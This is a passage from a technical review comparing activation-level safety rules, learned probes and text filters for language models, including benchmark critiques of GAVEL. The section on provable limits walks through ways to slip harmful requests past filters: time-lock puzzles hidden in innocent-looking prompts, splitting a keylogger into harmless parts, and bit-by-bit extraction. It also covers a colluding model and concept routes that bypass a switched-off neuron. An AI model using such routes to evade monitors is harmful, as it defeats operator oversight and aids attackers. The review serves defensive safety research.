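In a follow-up from July 2026, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues train a separate set of faces for each of the 14 BeaverTails categories. An operator therefore knows from the start which category a set covers, such as drug abuse, although the individual faces within it still have no names.

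They also replace the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They group the unsafe examples of a category by their SAE features and use the centre of each group as the starting direction of a face. With random starting directions, a category needed 4 to 25 faces for the best results. With the SAE, two faces were enough in 12 of the 13 categories they report for the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B.

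Two faces per category would be easier to inspect than a polytope with 20 to 30. However, the procedure chooses the number of faces by how cleanly the unsafe examples fall into groups, not by which number classifies best. On a smaller model, two faces were clearly less accurate than a larger number for some categories.

Uehara and colleagues also try a curved boundary, a cone around the unsafe examples. For a feature vector *z*, the score is

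*s* = (*z* − *a*) · φ − ‖*z* − *a*‖ cos α,

where *a* is the tip of the cone, φ its central direction (with length 1) and α its opening angle, measured from the centre. A positive score means unsafe.

If face 1 from the earlier example becomes a cone with an angle of 45 degrees, its tip is at (2, 0). The point (3, 2) then scores 1 − 2.24 × 0.71 = −0.58 and counts as safe, although it was unsafe under the flat face. The point (4, 1) scores 0.42 and remains unsafe. At 90 degrees the second term disappears, and the cone becomes the flat face. A cone can therefore mark off a narrower unsafe region, but it adds one more learned number that someone has to interpret.

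The paper tests only whether the constraints classify activations correctly. It proposes that a violation could trigger steering, but doesn't try this.

### Predicting where a reply will lead

While the polytope checks the current activation, latent reachability is a way to predict whether the model is heading toward harm later in the reply, even if nothing is wrong yet. The idea comes from control engineering, where engineers use it to find, for example, the positions from which a vehicle can no longer avoid a collision.

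Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, start with a function ℓ(*z*) that is zero or negative when the text so far is harmful. The value of the state *z*_*t* at token *t* is then the lowest score from there to the end of the reply:

*V*(*z*_*t*) = min ℓ(*z*_τ) for τ from *t* to *T*.

Suppose ℓ is 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 over four steps. A monitor that uses only the current score reacts at the fourth step. *V* is −0.2 from the first step, so a monitor that knew *V* could react immediately.

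The monitor has to estimate *V* during generation, because the rest of the reply doesn't exist yet. Karnik and Bansal train a small neural network on activations from completed replies, and compute the targets backwards from the end:

*V*(*z*_*t*) = (1 − γ) ℓ(*z*_*t*) + γ min(ℓ(*z*_*t*), *V*(*z*_*t*+1)).

With γ = 0.9, the four values in the example become −0.07, −0.12, −0.17 and −0.2, so the warning grows stronger as the harm comes closer. A simpler variant uses the score of the finished reply as the training target at every step.

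If the estimate is at or below a chosen threshold, the method tries small random changes to the activation, up to a fixed size, and uses the one with the highest estimated value. Otherwise it makes no change. An operator could also use the estimate to stop the reply or send it to a person.

The paper describes harm as inevitable once *V* is zero or negative. This holds only for the exact value of *V*, which the network estimates. The derivation also assumes that the model always outputs its most likely next token, although chat services usually sample from several. It treats the latest activation at one layer as the model's whole state, but the next token also depends on stored computations for all earlier tokens.

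Karnik and Bansal take their definition of harm from a text filter. They set ℓ to 0.5 minus the probability that the text is offensive, as estimated by a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. A polite phishing e-mail is unlikely to sound offensive, so the method would probably treat it as safe throughout. An operator could substitute a better classifier, but the activation monitor would still learn to predict that classifier's output. The benefit of using activations in this design is that they can provide an earlier warning.

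### Computing the output through named concepts

The methods above edit a model that would work without them. Concept bottleneck language models, by contrast, compute their output through the concepts.

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, first built a concept bottleneck model that classifies text. ChatGPT proposed concepts for each class, and a separate model scored how well every training text matched them. The researchers then trained one neuron per concept, and a final layer that predicts the class from those neurons alone. In one example, the model classed a review as negative because of the restaurant's prices, even though the reviewer loved the lobster. When the researchers switched off the "overpriced" neuron, the model relied on "amazing flavors" and "generous portion sizes" and classed the review as positive.

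Writing text requires far more information than any list of concepts holds, so Sun and colleagues added a group of unnamed neurons alongside the named ones in their text-generating version. The final layer computes the score of each possible next token as a weighted sum over both groups. If the unnamed neurons also encode that the e-mail is phishing, the model can get around the rule and keep writing it after the operator has switched off the phishing neuron.

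To prevent this, the researchers train a linear classifier to recognise the named concepts from the unnamed neurons, and at the same time train those neurons to make it fail. The neurons' loss is Σ *p* log *p*, where each *p* is the classifier's probability for one concept. With two concepts, the loss is 0 when the classifier is certain and −0.69 when it gives each concept a probability of 0.5. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the classifier's probabilities towards being equal. Without this step, turning up a named neuron changed the generated text much less reliably, so the detour is a real problem and the training reduces it.

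A linear check can miss information about phishing that the model still uses through neurons the rule doesn't name. Suppose two such neurons, *u*₁ and *u*₂, have the same sign (both 1 or both −1) in phishing texts and opposite signs in others. No linear classifier can separate the two cases, but the final layer can still use the difference. If it scores two phishing words with *u*₁ + *u*₂ and −*u*₁ − *u*₂, and two harmless words with *u*₁ − *u*₂ and *u*₂ − *u*₁, then a phishing word has the top score when the signs match, and a harmless word does when they differ. This example is constructed, and the paper doesn't show that trained models do this, but the failure of a linear classifier doesn't rule it out.

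Sun and colleagues also trained a chatbot with four named neurons. Two detect whether a request is harmless or harmful, and two make the reply harmless or toxic. Users set the reply neurons themselves. An operator could instead write the rule "if the harmful-request neuron fires, turn up the harmless-reply neuron".

Other designs differ in where the concepts come from. *Concept Layers* (2025) adds the bottleneck to a model that is already trained. It represents each concept by the activation the model computes for the concept's name, definition or related texts. The operator can weaken a concept before passing the vector back, such as "Politics" in an example about credit approval. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) learns its own concept dimensions at several layers instead of using a prepared list, so people have to work out afterwards what the dimensions represent.

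### What Steerling leaves outside its concepts

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is the largest attempt to build named concepts into a general language model. The company's *Steering Interpretable Language Models* claims that the model's concept module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts".

According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the model's concept module has about 33,000 concepts learned from labels, about 100,000 more discovered without labels, and a residual for whatever remains. A rule that names only labelled concepts therefore doesn't stop information from passing through the discovered concepts or the residual.

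*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how an earlier family of concept bottleneck models dealt with this by training the directions of the unlabelled part to be perpendicular to those of the labelled concepts. The two parts then can't use the same direction, but they can still carry the same information. For example, a unit pointing along (1, 0) and another pointing along (0, 1) could both become active on every phishing e-mail.

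Even among labelled concepts, suppressing one may not change the output, because others can contribute to the same word. In an invented example, the word "click" scores 3.2, with 1.2 from "phishing", 0.9 from "urgent notices", 0.8 from "web links" and 0.3 from the residual. Suppressing "phishing" lowers the score to 2.0, but if the next-best word scores 1.5, "click" is still the most likely choice. To stop phishing, an operator has to find the whole group of concepts that contributes to it, and some of them also contribute to harmless messages.

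Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes auditing a harmful output, such as instructions for an explosive device, to identify which concepts contributed to it. The operator then suppresses those concepts. Suppressing them for every request could also damage answers about mining or the history of warfare, so the operator would need a rule for when to suppress them.

A comment on the forum GreaterWrong about Guide Labs' announcement of the model raised the further objection that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts affecting its decisions. The architecture partly answers this, because each concept's contribution is a term in the sum that produces the output, but that doesn't establish that the contribution matches the label. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*,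 the labels apply to whole passages, and a missing label means "unknown", not "absent", so the model has to learn which words a concept covers.

### Which parts a person writes

All of these methods contain learned components, but they leave different decisions to the operator.

| Method | What people specify | What training or a search determines |
|---|---|---|
| **CAST** | Categories, example prompts, "or" and "not", the action | Condition vector, layer, threshold, direction of comparison |
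| **Safety Polytope** | Safe and unsafe examples, maximum number of faces | All the faces, which people interpret afterwards |
| **SAE follow-up** | Harm categories and labelled examples | The faces or cones within each category |
| **Latent reachability** | The text classifier that defines harm, the threshold for steering | The estimate of future harm |
| **Concept bottlenecks** | Usually the list of concepts, and which ones to change | How to detect each concept and how it affects the words |

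Only CAST and the concept bottlenecks let an operator state a policy using named concepts. The Safety Polytope and latent reachability use an explicit mathematical condition, but no one chose its content. A person can read that φ₇ · *f* must not exceed ξ₇ without knowing what the inequality forbids.

Google's *AASE* (2026) trains probes on a model's activations to detect harmful content, stop an agent from acting on instructions planted in its input, and enforce a company's own policies. The training uses contrasting pairs meant to isolate the relevant property from topic and style. The abstract reports strong detection results. The method monitors activations, but it learns the policy from training data instead of taking it as a formula.

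The difference matters when the policy changes, for example when a company that forbids its assistant to discuss contract terms decides to allow this for existing customers. With CAST, the company could keep the detector for contract terms and add a second condition, if it has or can extract a condition vector for existing customers. With a trained policy probe, it has to retrain the probe on new examples of what is now allowed, then infer from test cases whether the probe learned the exception.

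## What can be proved about monitors outside and inside the model

Testing can't rule out failures on untested inputs, so some researchers have looked for proofs. The best-known proofs show limits on filters that read text. One paper concludes from them that safety has to come from inside the model. This conclusion would favour rule layers only if the proofs support it and it applies to rule layers.

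### Judging meaning from text alone

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) ask whether a filter can reliably decide if a text's meaning is harmful, rather than just whether it contains a forbidden word. For requests that involve code, they rely on Rice's theorem (1953), under which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program might run a long calculation and delete the user's files once the calculation finishes. A perfect filter would have to determine whether the calculation ever finishes, and no general method can do that.

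Real computers have limited memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also rules out only a filter that never misses a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one. A filter can still catch every harmful program by blocking everything it can't verify as safe, but it will then block many harmless programs too.

Their other proof covers text of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, such as shifting each letter by three places, and that a coded harmful text is still harmful if the recipient can decode it. A filter with access only to the output, and not to the user's code, must then permit every output or none.

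Suppose a model can give only four replies, of which A and B are harmful and C and D are harmless. A user may have told the model to swap A and C. When the filter receives C, it could be a coded A, so the filter has to block it. The same argument applies to D, so the filter has to block every reply.

This proof depends on a very broad definition of harm. "The club meets on Tuesday" counts as harmful if someone might have a code in which it stands for a phishing e-mail. A real attacker rarely knows in advance what the model will write, so they must use a general method such as encryption, which usually produces gibberish that an operator can block. Many deployed filters also read the prompt, which may contain the coding instructions. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their strict result doesn't cover filters that check the prompt and the output together.

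They also describe an attack that splits a harmful task into harmless parts. In separate conversations, a user asks for an e-mail inviting people to download an attachment, a function that records keystrokes, and a function that sends a file to a remote server. Together these make a keylogger, a program that steals what people type. Even if a filter permitted only two replies, such as "yes" and "no", a user could in principle extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. At 8 bits per character, a 500-character e-mail would take 4,000 requests. A rule layer that checks each conversation separately has the same weakness, because the activations for one request need not reflect the others.

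### Hiding a request from a weaker filter

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, derive limits on prompt filters that have less computing power than the model they protect. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model, since otherwise the operator could replace the model with the one used in the filter. An attacker can exploit this difference with a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes too long for the filter to solve.

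To make one, the attacker multiplies two prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a starting number *r*. The solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

the remainder after squaring *r* a total of *t* times and dividing by *n*. With *p* = 3, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 5, a solver who knows only *n* = 33 has to compute 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4, one after another. The attacker knows *p* and *q*, and can reduce the exponent 2⁵ = 32 to its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 20, which is 12. The answer is the same, since 2¹² also leaves a remainder of 4. The shortcut saves little here, but with very large primes and a *t* in the millions it makes the puzzle far easier to create than to solve.

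The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key.
2. The attacker hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking prompt. Where a text generator would choose at random between "the" and "a", a hidden 0 selects "the" and a hidden 1 selects "a".
3. The filter receives a prompt that looks like any other, and it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.
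4. The model recovers the hidden bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is an attacker and a model for which this attack works. No filter much faster than the model can distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones with more than a small advantage over guessing. The proof assumes that repeated squaring has no shortcut for someone who doesn't know *p* and *q*. Nobody has proved this, although decades of cryptographic practice support it. The model behaves normally on nearly all innocent prompts, so testing it beforehand is unlikely to reveal the problem. If the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key, the request stays hidden even from filters with far more computing power.

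For output filters, Ball and colleagues prove that any model has a counterpart that gives harmful replies no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The puzzle is now in the reply. A "harmfulness oracle", which represents the reply's consequences in the world, solves the puzzle and rates the harm, but neither the model nor the filter can consult the oracle.

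The proof can use any definition of harm, and it uses one that is very hard to compute. Ball and colleagues point out that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a harder case is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client. A fake bank message is much easier to recognise, and someone who simply asks for one hasn't encrypted the request.

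These theorems concern models built to find and solve hidden puzzles, so they don't predict how often Llama Guard misses ordinary phishing requests. Ball and colleagues accept that such a model may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography that once looked artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of over 60 million dollars from Ethereum contracts in 2016. The theorems are a good reason not to rely on a filter alone when the model may be untrustworthy, but they aren't evidence that filters fail against most misuse.

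### Whether the failure of filters favours internal rules

Ball and colleagues prove that some models can't be made safe by filters outside the model. Their conclusion that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals" is broader than their theorems support, because it covers all models. The theorems also don't show that a monitor inside the model would succeed.

Access to activations would help against the prompt attack, because once the model has decrypted the request, it processes the plain version. A monitor that reads the activations at that point doesn't need to solve the puzzle. However, the proof lets someone design the model freely, and that designer could make it process hidden requests in an unusual internal format that concept detectors trained on ordinary text might not recognise. The paper doesn't analyse this case. Glukhov and colleagues explicitly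 leave out methods that use internal representations, and warn that guarantees for them "could be hard to establish".

A model's activations may also not contain information about whether a program it writes is harmful. That can depend on what happens when the program runs, and the model can write the program without working that out.

Ball and colleagues argue more broadly that intelligence can't be separated from judgment. A rule layer separates them, because its detectors are much smaller than the model and its formulas can't reason about a new situation. If the argument is right, it favours training the model to judge requests well over adding rules to its activations.

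### What a full record of activations contains

The positive case for activations starts from the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory:

*I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

If the text of a conversation can be worked out from the complete record of a model's activations, then the activations contain at least as much information as the text about whether the conversation is harmful. The best possible monitor of activations is therefore no worse than the best possible text filter, because it could reconstruct the text and apply that filter.

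In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that activations almost always identify the prompt. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between the model's final activations is a function of its weights. This function is so smooth that it is zero either for all weights or only for a vanishingly small set of them. The researchers rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same activation. The researchers also prove that this remains true after ordinary training.

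They also recover prompts from activations in practice. Their algorithm computes the activation for each possible first token, keeps the token whose activation matches the observed one, and then does the same for the next position. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same final activation.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out that the proof treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Nikolaou and colleagues also list heavy rounding as a possible source of collisions. This matters little for a safeguard, because an operator who can record activations can also save the text.

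A more serious problem is that the argument works in both directions. A monitor with the full transcript and the model's weights can calculate the activations by running the model again, so it has the same information as a monitor with the activations. A filter has less only if it lacks part of the text, such as a hidden system prompt, or can't run the model. This fits Oldfield and colleagues' finding that monitors lost little when they used activations from a second run.

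What activations do offer is computation that the model has already done. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise. They define the usable information in *X* about *Y* as

*I*_V(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_V(*Y*) − *H*_V(*Y*|*X*),

where V is the set of predictors the observer can run. *H*_V(*Y*) is the lowest average prediction error such a predictor can achieve without *X*, and *H*_V(*Y*|*X*) is the lowest with it. The error on one case is −log of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct answer.

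Suppose half of all coded requests are harmful. A small filter that can't break the code can only guess, with an error of 1 bit per request, so the coded text gives it no usable information. If the model decodes the request, a probe on its activations might assign a probability of 0.9 to the correct answer each time. Its error would then be about 0.15 bits, so the activations would provide at least 0.85 bits of usable information. The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information, because computation such as decoding can increase it.

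The strongest theoretical reason to read activations is a proof about the best possible monitor. A linear probe may fail to extract something from the activations that a large text classifier works out from the words, so the proof doesn't establish that a probe beats Llama Guard.

### Two conversations with the same concept values

Every practical monitor discards information. A linear probe reduces an activation to one weighted sum. With weights (1, 1), for example, the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) both score 4. A rule layer keeps only the values of its concepts. In GAVEL these are 23 yes/no values, one for each cognitive element. A value is "yes" if its element appears at any token in a window, which Rozenfeld and colleagues usually set to the whole conversation. The rule receives 23 bits, while a single activation of 4,000 numbers takes up 64,000 bits at 16 bits per number.

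In one conversation, the user asks for the fake bank message. In another, the user asks for a birthday poem and later asks how to download a bank statement, and the model tells them to click "Statements". We assume that the detector makes no mistakes and that the elements not shown are absent from both conversations.

| Cognitive element | Fake bank message | Poem, then help with statement |
|---|---|---|
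| **Creating content** | Yes | Yes |
| **Directing someone to click** | Yes | Yes |
| **Directing someone to grant something** | No | No |
| **Asking for personal information** | No | No |
| **Phishing rule** | Refuse | Refuse |

The activations differ, but the values that reach the rule are identical, so any formula over those values would give the same result for both conversations. A shorter window might separate the poem from the instruction to click, but it wouldn't help with the club newsletter, where both elements occur together. For that, the operator would need another concept, such as impersonating an organisation.

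### Measuring the loss from a restricted input

In *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, Li and Shen (2026) offer a way to measure this problem by comparing a controller that receives only selected features with one that knows the full situation. Both choose from the same responses, and each choice has a loss between 0 and 1 for being unsafe or unhelpful. The features are "decision-sufficient" if the best controller that uses them has the same average loss as the best one with full knowledge.

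Suppose the two conversations above are equally common and have these invented losses:

| | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Fake bank message** | 0 | 1 |
| **Poem, then help with statement** | 0.4 | 0 |

A controller with full knowledge refuses the first and answers the second, for an average loss of 0. A controller that receives identical inputs for both has to treat them alike. Its average loss is 0.2 if it refuses both and 0.5 if it answers both, so it can't do better than 0.2. Li and Shen call the unavoidable difference between 0.2 and 0 the information gap.

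They separate it from two other sources of loss. The accessibility gap comes from limits on the kind of rule allowed, and the fitting gap comes from choosing a poor rule of that kind. If an operator's rule misses both conversations, the loss is 0.5, and the extra 0.3 is a fitting gap that a better rule would remove. Removing the other 0.2 requires a different input. GAVEL's formulas have no accessibility gap when the choice is between refusing and answering, because "and", "or" and "not" can express any yes/no function of 23 values. Keeping the rules short enough to read can create an accessibility gap.

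Li and Shen tested features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on three small models. The controller had to choose whether to ask for clarification, refuse or assist. Two requests to SmolLM2 had the same policy, and the two selected features were off for both. One user wanted an acknowledgement, an accessible meeting and a referral, and the other wanted fabricated supporting documents.

| Loss from human ratings | Ask | Refuse | Assist |
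|---|---|---|---|
| **Meeting and referral** | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| **Fabricated documents** | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |

Choosing separately gives an average loss of 0.050, compared with 0.3125 for the best shared choice, which is to refuse both. Li and Shen picked this pair afterwards to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. On 96 situations from policy areas they hadn't used to select features, the average information gap was 0.117 with one SAE and 0.108 with another, even though the controller also received the policy text.

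Two features are far fewer than GAVEL's 23 concepts, and nobody trained them to represent a policy. Many gaps disappeared when the controller received more features, up to 64. This doesn't show that more features are enough, because once every test situation has its own pattern, a lookup table can store the best answer for each and still fail on new situations. What the features represent matters as well as their number. Two bits can encode the correct choice among three responses if they capture the right distinctions.

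The results from another model, Qwen2.5, are more direct evidence on how to combine features. With 16 on/off features, the best weighted sum had an accessibility gap of 0.047. Allowing pairs of features to count together reduced the gap to 0.007, and allowing groups of three removed it. This supports rules that combine concepts, although these combinations were found by an optimiser, not a person writing a policy. The Qwen2.5 scores also came from an automatic judge. On SmolLM2, where Li and Shen had both automatic and human scores, the correlation between the two kinds of loss was only 0.38.

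### What a guarantee about a safe region covers

Some safeguards on activations allow formal guarantees. An operator can prove that GAVEL's software refuses whenever a formula over its concept values is true. The 23 yes/no values have about 8.4 million combinations, so a computer can check every one, for example to confirm that two rules never call for conflicting actions. Such a proof takes the concept values as given and doesn't show that the detector got them right.

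Guarantees about steering have a similar limit. In the Safety Polytope, "safe" means only that the activation's features satisfy every learned inequality. *BarrierSteer* (2026) allows curved boundaries. It trains functions *b*_*k* on examples labelled safe or unsafe and counts an activation *h* as safe if *b*_*k*(*h*) ≥ 0 for every *k*. It then steers with control barrier functions, a technique engineers use to keep a machine within set limits. Even if the steering works perfectly, it guarantees only that the activation lies inside the learned region, not that every activation there leads to a harmless reply.

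Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies. For 950 of them, the activations lie inside the region, and 19 of those replies are harmful. The other 50 lie outside, and 40 of them are harmful. Steering then moves all 50 inside, which satisfies the guarantee whether or not the replies become less harmful. If their rate of harm falls to the 2 percent of the other replies, the total drops from 59 harmful replies to 20. If steering changes the activations but not what the replies help someone do, the total remains 59.

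An operator can estimate the real rate of harmful replies only by checking steered replies. If reviewers examine 1,000 chosen at random and find no harm, the rate is below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, provided the reviewers can recognise harm. That estimate applies only to the mix of requests that was sampled, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the harmful replies that remain inside the region.

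## Benchmark comparisons of rules, learned probes and text classifiers

GAVEL reports the most complete experiment on written rules applied to a model's activations. The experiment also includes a learned classifier on activations and several text classifiers, so readers can roughly estimate how much of GAVEL's result comes from reading activations and how much comes from the rules.

### GAVEL's test on nine kinds of misuse

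Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse. In five, a user wants phishing messages, database attacks (SQL injection), racist content, anti-LGBTQ content or election propaganda. In the other four, the model reinforces a user's delusions or runs a scam as a tax official, a romantic partner or an online shop's customer service. For each kind, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse conversations of 7 to 18 exchanges, which GPT-5 checked, and 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. The harmless conversations for racism, for example, included questions about the history of particular ethnic groups. The researchers used 50 of the misuse conversations of each kind to set thresholds and kept the other 100 for the test.

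The researchers trained the detector for cognitive elements, a small recurrent network that processes five tokens at a time, on different material. GPT-4.1 wrote 300 short example texts per element, and Mistral-7B revised them while instructed to think about that element. The researchers recorded Mistral-7B's activations during the revision and trained the detector to recognise the elements from them. They used no harmless conversations in training.

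The table gives averages over the nine categories. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless conversations that pass, so a safeguard that flags nothing scores 0.5.

| Method | Reads | AUC | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GAVEL** | Activations | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| **Classifier without rules** | Activations | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| **CAST, adapted** | Activations | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
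| **Llama Guard 4** | Text | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| **OpenAI's moderation service** | Text | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

AUC is calculated from scores, but a Boolean rule gives only a yes or a no. GAVEL therefore scores a rule that joins elements with "and" by taking the geometric mean of their probabilities. Two elements at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.85, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, so one missing element lowers the score sharply. The formula covers only "and", although six of the nine rules also contain "or".

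### What the rules add

GAVEL and the classifier without rules both read Mistral-7B's activations, so comparing them isolates the effect of the decision method better than any other pair in the table. The classifier learned the nine kinds of misuse from 9,000 complete conversations. GAVEL's average false positive rate was almost zero, compared with 7 percent for the classifier, and its recall was slightly higher (about 94 percent compared with 91).

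In one harmless conversation from the paper, a user asks for database queries that compute average salaries and rank employees, and the assistant writes them. All the baselines flagged this as an attack. GAVEL did not, because its rule requires incorrect SQL syntax as well as the writing of a query.

Phishing and elections account for nearly all of the gap between the classifier and GAVEL. The classifier flagged 35 percent of the harmless conversations related to phishing and 12 percent of those related to elections. Across the other seven categories, its balanced accuracy averaged 0.96, the same as GAVEL's, and it did better than GAVEL on database attacks and tax scams.

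The classifier was also trained only on misuse, whereas a deployed probe would normally be trained on harmless examples too. It therefore learned to tell nine kinds of misuse apart, but not to tell phishing from harmless talk about phishing. Adding harmless examples might have removed much of this problem. GAVEL's detector also did without them, which is a practical advantage when such examples are scarce. It remains unclear whether rules would still beat a probe trained on both.

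### What the activations add

Among the learned classifiers, reading activations brought no advantage. Llama Guard 4 had slightly higher balanced accuracy than the activation classifier and less than half its false positive rate, even though it used its standard weights and was not trained on these conversations. OpenAI's service did worse, mainly because of gaps in what its policy covers. It flagged almost nothing in five categories, including delusions and election propaganda, for which it has no category. In the other four, its balanced accuracy was between 0.86 and 1.00.

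For written policies, the nearest comparison uses GPT-4 as a judge of the plain text. Rozenfeld and colleagues gave it the definitions behind GAVEL's rules, and also tried it without them. Averaging their results over the nine categories gives:

| | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| **GAVEL** | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| **GPT-4 with the definitions** | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| **GPT-4 without the definitions** | 0.92 | 0.00 |

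GPT-4 matched GAVEL's recall, and the researchers conclude that reading the text is enough to detect overt violations. GAVEL's detector is far smaller than GPT-4, so it reached the same recall with much less compute.

The definitions raised GPT-4's recall on elections from 0.66 to 0.85, but also raised its false positive rate from 0.00 to 0.30. GAVEL's election rule covers any created content about electoral politics. Read literally, that includes a neutral article on voting systems, and GPT-4 may have read it that way. GAVEL's false positive rate on elections was 0.01, so its detector seems to respond to something narrower than the rule's wording.

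Activations did make a clear difference in a separate test on deceptive marketing. An instruction told a model to promote a particular medical service covertly while seeming to give unbiased advice. The rule was

healthcare AND (being deceptive OR promoting) AND (building trust OR role playing).

GAVEL detected 73 percent of 250 deceptive conversations, while GPT-4 detected 24 percent. On 100 honest conversations, GAVEL raised one false alarm and GPT-4 raised none.

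This is the paper's best evidence that activations can reveal something that is hard to find in undisguised text, but the result has other possible explanations. GPT-4 gave a single yes or no and raised no false alarms, so it may have been too reluctant to flag text, in which case a looser instruction would have caught more. If Mistral-7B's input contained the instruction to deceive and GPT-4's did not, GAVEL also had more information. The test also didn't include an activation classifier without rules, so it can't show whether the rule contributed anything.

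In a smaller experiment, the researchers translated four of the categories into Spanish and Mandarin. GAVEL's average recall stayed between 92 and 96 percent, even though its detector's example texts were all in English. An operator could therefore write examples in one language and cover others. The researchers did not run a text classifier on the translations, so the result doesn't show an advantage over text classifiers.

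### Problems with the data and the baselines

GPT-4.1 wrote both the detector's training examples and its test conversations, so the two may share a style that real users don't use. The researchers also wrote the rules for scenarios they chose themselves. For example, GAVEL's phishing rule also covers the club newsletter, yet GAVEL raised almost no false alarms on the phishing controls. Either few of the controls were legitimate messages like the newsletter, or the detector missed the rule's elements in them.

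Rozenfeld and colleagues also ran tests on data from other groups. An automated tool read a description of each dataset and generated the elements, the rules and the training texts. Recall was 0.97 for political risk, 0.91 and 0.98 for two kinds of hate speech, and 0.76 for phishing. Rozenfeld and colleagues give no false positive rates for these tests, which matters because a rule can reach high recall by flagging nearly everything.

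The type of activation and the layers were chosen by comparing results on the same nine misuse categories used for the final figures, which tends to inflate those figures. The type of activation made a large difference. Recall for racism was 1.00 with the outputs of the attention mechanism (the part of a layer that mixes in information from other tokens), but 0.31 with hidden states.

The table for that comparison is also inconsistent with the main one. It gives GAVEL's chosen configuration a false positive rate of 0.09 for racism and 0.14 for e-commerce scams, while the main table gives 0.00 for both and the comparison with GPT-4 gives 0.02 and 0.04. A different threshold could explain the racism figure, since recall was also slightly higher. It is a poor explanation for the e-commerce figure, because recall was about 0.9 in every table. With 500 controls, a rate of 0.14 means 70 false alarms,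 while a rate that rounds to 0.00 means at most two.

Some AUC values for the baselines are doubtful as well. In every category, the AUC of OpenAI's service equals its balanced accuracy, which happens when AUC is computed from yes/no verdicts instead of scores. For delusions, Llama Guard 4's balanced accuracy and false positive rate imply that it caught about 73 percent of the misuse while flagging 1 percent of the controls. Its AUC must therefore be at least about 0.7, but the table gives 0.62. Balanced accuracy is safer for comparing GAVEL with text filters.

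CAST's poor result in the GAVEL experiment is weak evidence against CAST. Lee and colleagues tested how often the steered model refused, whereas the GAVEL experiment joined each long conversation into one string and flagged it if the activations' projection onto a vector exceeded a threshold. The experiment also left out CAST's search for whether to flag scores above or below the threshold. This omission mattered, because CAST's AUC of 0.08 for tax scams means it ranked about 92 percent of the pairs of harmful and harmless conversations in the wrong order. Reversing the comparison would raise that AUC to 0.92, and reversing it in all three categories with an AUC below 0.5 would raise the average from 0.68 to about 0.82. For e-commerce scams, CAST ranked conversations well (AUC 0.94), but at its threshold it flagged 96 percent of the harmless ones.

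GPT-4.1 wrote both sides of every conversation, so Mistral-7B apparently processed the misuse as input and didn't generate it. GAVEL is meant to monitor a model's own replies, and these results don't measure its recall on them. Which model wrote a given text matters little, since running a model on an identical transcript reproduces its activations, but Mistral-7B would word its own phishing messages differently and might refuse some requests.

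### False alarms on ordinary conversations

Closely related controls are a hard test for a single rule, but most conversations in a chat service have nothing to do with any rule. Rozenfeld and colleagues therefore ran GAVEL on 1,000 harmless conversations from two public collections. It flagged 8.8 percent of the UltraChat conversations and 0.8 percent of those from DialogueSum.

Suppose a service has one million conversations, of which 0.1 percent, or 1,000, are misuse. At 95 percent recall, GAVEL would catch 950 of them.

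| | At 8.8% false positives | At 0.8% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse flagged** | 950 | 950 |
| **Harmless conversations flagged** | 87,912 | 7,992 |
| **Share of alarms that are correct** | 1.1% | 10.6% |

At the higher rate, nearly 88,000 harmless conversations end in a refusal if the rule refuses when triggered. The false positive rate would have to be just under 0.1 percent for half of the alarms to be correct.

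The UltraChat figure is probably closer to what a chat service would see, because UltraChat consists of model-written conversations between a user and an assistant, while DialogueSum consists of everyday dialogues between people. The lower figure, 0.8 percent, is also uncertain. If the researchers split the 1,000 conversations evenly between the two datasets, it represents four false alarms, and the true rate could be from about 0.2 to 2 percent.

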